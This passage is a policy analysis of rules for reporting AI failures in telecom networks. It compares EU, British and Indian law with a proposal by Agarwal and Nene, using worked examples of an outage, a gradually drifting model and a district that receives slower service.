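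The AI Act defines a serious incident much more narrowly, as an AI system failure that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025.

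Agarwal and Nene argue that the requirement of irreversible disruption would exclude gradual decline and biased service. They are right about gradual decline, but biased service could still qualify as a breach of fundamental rights. They quote that part of the definition without considering it in their criticism. They also pay little attention to the fact that the duty to report applies only to high-risk systems. Most network models probably aren't in that category, so the Act would not require their failures to be reported, however much damage they did.

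Their own definition, by contrast, is too broad, because every learned model sometimes produces an unpredictable outcome and the definition sets no minimum size. Read literally, it would count as an incident each of the 9.5 million legitimate calls that the hypothetical spam filter wrongly flagged. Agarwal and Nene avoid requiring a report for every such error by making reporting compulsory only for "high-risk" incidents, but they leave the regulator to define that term. If the regulator sets the threshold by the size of an outage, gradual decline and bias will again go unreported.

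### An outage, a slow decline and a neglected district

Suppose an operator has a million subscribers who each make five calls a day, and its network normally drops 1% of calls. Three things go wrong in different years:

- *Outage.* A network agent applies a faulty configuration, and the whole network fails for five hours. Engineers restore it, and nobody is hurt.
- *Slow decline.* A handover model drifts as new buildings go up. Over nine months the share of dropped calls rises steadily from 1% to 2%.
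- *Neglected district.* A model that balances load gives 10,000 people in one district downloads 30% slower than in similar districts for a year. Everything still works.

| | Outage | Slow decline | Neglected district |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, because service returned and nobody was hurt | No | Only if the system is high-risk and the gap breaches fundamental-rights law |
| EU network-security law | Yes, with a first warning within 24 hours | Probably not | Probably not |
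| British telecom law | Yes | Possibly, if the effect becomes significant | Probably not |
| Indian incident rules now in force | Yes | No | No |
| TRAI's draft | Almost certainly | Depends on the severity grades | Depends on the severity grades |
| Agarwal and Nene's proposal | Yes | An incident, but reportable only if high-risk | An incident, but reportable only if high-risk |

Nearly all outages end, so a requirement of irreversible disruption, read literally, would exclude most of them. The Optus failure lasted about 14 hours and probably would not have met it, though the deaths linked to that outage might have made it reportable if a high-risk AI system had been responsible. The operator in the example would still have to report the outage to European regulators under the NIS2 Directive, which covers the security of networks and information systems and applies to severe disruption whether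 or not an attacker caused it. After the first warning, the operator must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month.

Agarwal and Nene accept that India's general cyber-incident rules are broad enough to cover a complete outage. Telecom-specific rules from 2024 require reports within six hours, but only for events that pose a real or potential risk to "telecom cyber security". An operator could argue that an accidental error by its own software poses no such risk.

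At average traffic, a five-hour outage would stop about 1.04 million calls (5 million calls a day × 5/24). The gradually drifting model drops an extra 0.5% of calls on average over 270 days, or 6.75 million calls, more than six times as many. The outage may still be worse, because people can usually redial a dropped call but couldn't reach anyone during those five hours. But a rule that covers only sudden events would miss the drifting model, which affected more calls.

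The decline has no clear start, so the operator has no obvious moment to report it. India's service-quality regulations provide some protection because they limit dropped calls whatever the cause. But TRAI has long set that limit at 2%, so this network might comply throughout. The British definition explicitly includes performance, which gives Ofcom a stronger basis for acting, but operators' reports mostly concern lost service.

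EU law forbids discrimination by race or ethnic origin in access to goods and services, including unintended discrimination that has no good justification. A 2015 case concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but at about eye level elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be unlawful discrimination, and that a non-Roma shopkeeper in the district could also rely on the law.

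A network model that gave such a district slower downloads might breach the same European rule, but that rule wouldn't help a district that was merely poor or rural. The US court that struck down the digital discrimination rule limited the underlying law to intentional discrimination. The gap in speeds might go unnoticed unless someone compared districts. Agarwal and Nene point out that India's cybersecurity and data-protection laws wouldn't require a report, because the service still works and no personal data have leaked.

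### Why do companies keep failures to themselves?

Agarwal and Nene list around 30 barriers to reporting. Many are practical, such as too little staff time or training, vague definitions, and the lack of a standard form or secure channel. Others come from fear of losing customers, looking incompetent, facing a penalty or giving a claimant evidence. Companies may also worry that sharing information with competitors would break privacy or competition law.

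Most of this list comes from research on reporting cyberattacks and medical errors, because few researchers have studied the barriers to reporting AI failures. Agarwal and Nene think two of these barriers are worse for AI, because engineers may be unable to find out why a complex model failed, and because intense public interest makes an "AI failure" more embarrassing than an ordinary fault.

They also mention free riding, which could keep even an honest company silent. Suppose four operators use the same vendor's model and one discovers a fault. Reporting it would cost that operator ₹5 million in staff time and lost business, and would save each of the other three ₹2 million. The total saving of ₹6 million is more than the cost, but the operator that found the fault has no financial reason to report it because it already knows about the fault.

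Public databases can't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC collection rely on public submissions, and the OECD's monitor searches news reports. They record a chatbot's offensive answers well, because users see them and journalists write about them. But a handover model may get worse for months without leaving any public record. Agarwal and Nene add that the databases draw heavily on Western newspapers and often omit a failure's cause, its severity and the system version.

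Agarwal and Nene mainly recommend that India's telecom rules make reports of high-risk AI failures compulsory, while letting customers and vendors report voluntarily. An existing body would collect the reports and publish an anonymous database with standard categories. Companies that report in good faith would get some protection from liability. Agarwal and Nene also want regular risk assessments, fairness and robustness tests as part of telecom equipment certification, and international cooperation. They suggest first trying the reporting system in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial that India's 2023 telecommunications law allows.

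TRAI's draft includes compulsory reporting and risk classes, and the reports would apparently go to TRAI. The draft does not appear to protect companies that report in good faith, which could discourage them from placing a borderline incident in either of the two grades that must be reported.

Choosing a body to receive reports is difficult. Agarwal and Nene want a specialised technical organisation under some government oversight, and warn that a government department could face conflicts of interest. But one of their two candidates, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, belongs to the Department of Telecommunications, which also oversees the state-owned operator BSNL. The other, TRAI, is more independent of BSNL, but companies may hesitate to report mistakes to their regulator.

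In US aviation, pilots and other staff can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar telecom scheme could accept confidential reports of near misses while the regulator investigates major outages as usual.

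### How much should operators have to report?

One objection to a broad reporting duty is that it would be expensive and flood regulators with trivial reports. Experience with data protection partly supports this. In September 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, Britain's data regulator was receiving about 500 calls a week about data breaches. In roughly a third of them, the organisation decided after talking to the regulator's staff that it had nothing to report. Companies facing large fines tend to report too much when they aren't sure what they have to report.

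Automatic monitoring could make this worse. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 cells every week for an unusual fall in quality, and the check gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy cells. It would produce about 100 false alarms a week, or 5,200 a year. If 50 cells a year had a real problem and the check found them all, fewer than one report in a hundred would be correct. Small operators would struggle to investigate so many reports. Agarwal and Nene accept that duties may have to start gradually or vary with a company's resources.

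Raising the reporting threshold for individual events is a poor way to reduce false alarms, because it also excludes reports of slow declines and neglected districts. US rules, for example, generally require a mobile operator to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 people for half an hour. This formula is easy to apply to lost service but doesn't suit a district where downloads are slow even though every phone works.

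A better arrangement would separate urgent events from gradual ones. Operators would report serious outages and any loss of access to emergency calls within hours. For everything else, they would send the regulator quarterly statistics, such as dropped calls and the speeds of the slowest users, broken down by district and handset age. They would also mark the date each new model version took control. A regulator could then see whether quality fell after an update without reading a separate report for every bad cell. Operators already collect most of these figures, so the extra cost should be moderate.

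The reports should not depend on proof that AI caused a failure. An operator may need months to establish the cause, and it has a reason to blame something other than AI. It can much more easily state whether an AI component was involved in the decision, which version was running, and whether engineers have ruled the component out as a cause. Regulators such as Ofcom could add those questions to the outage reports they already receive, without waiting for a new law.
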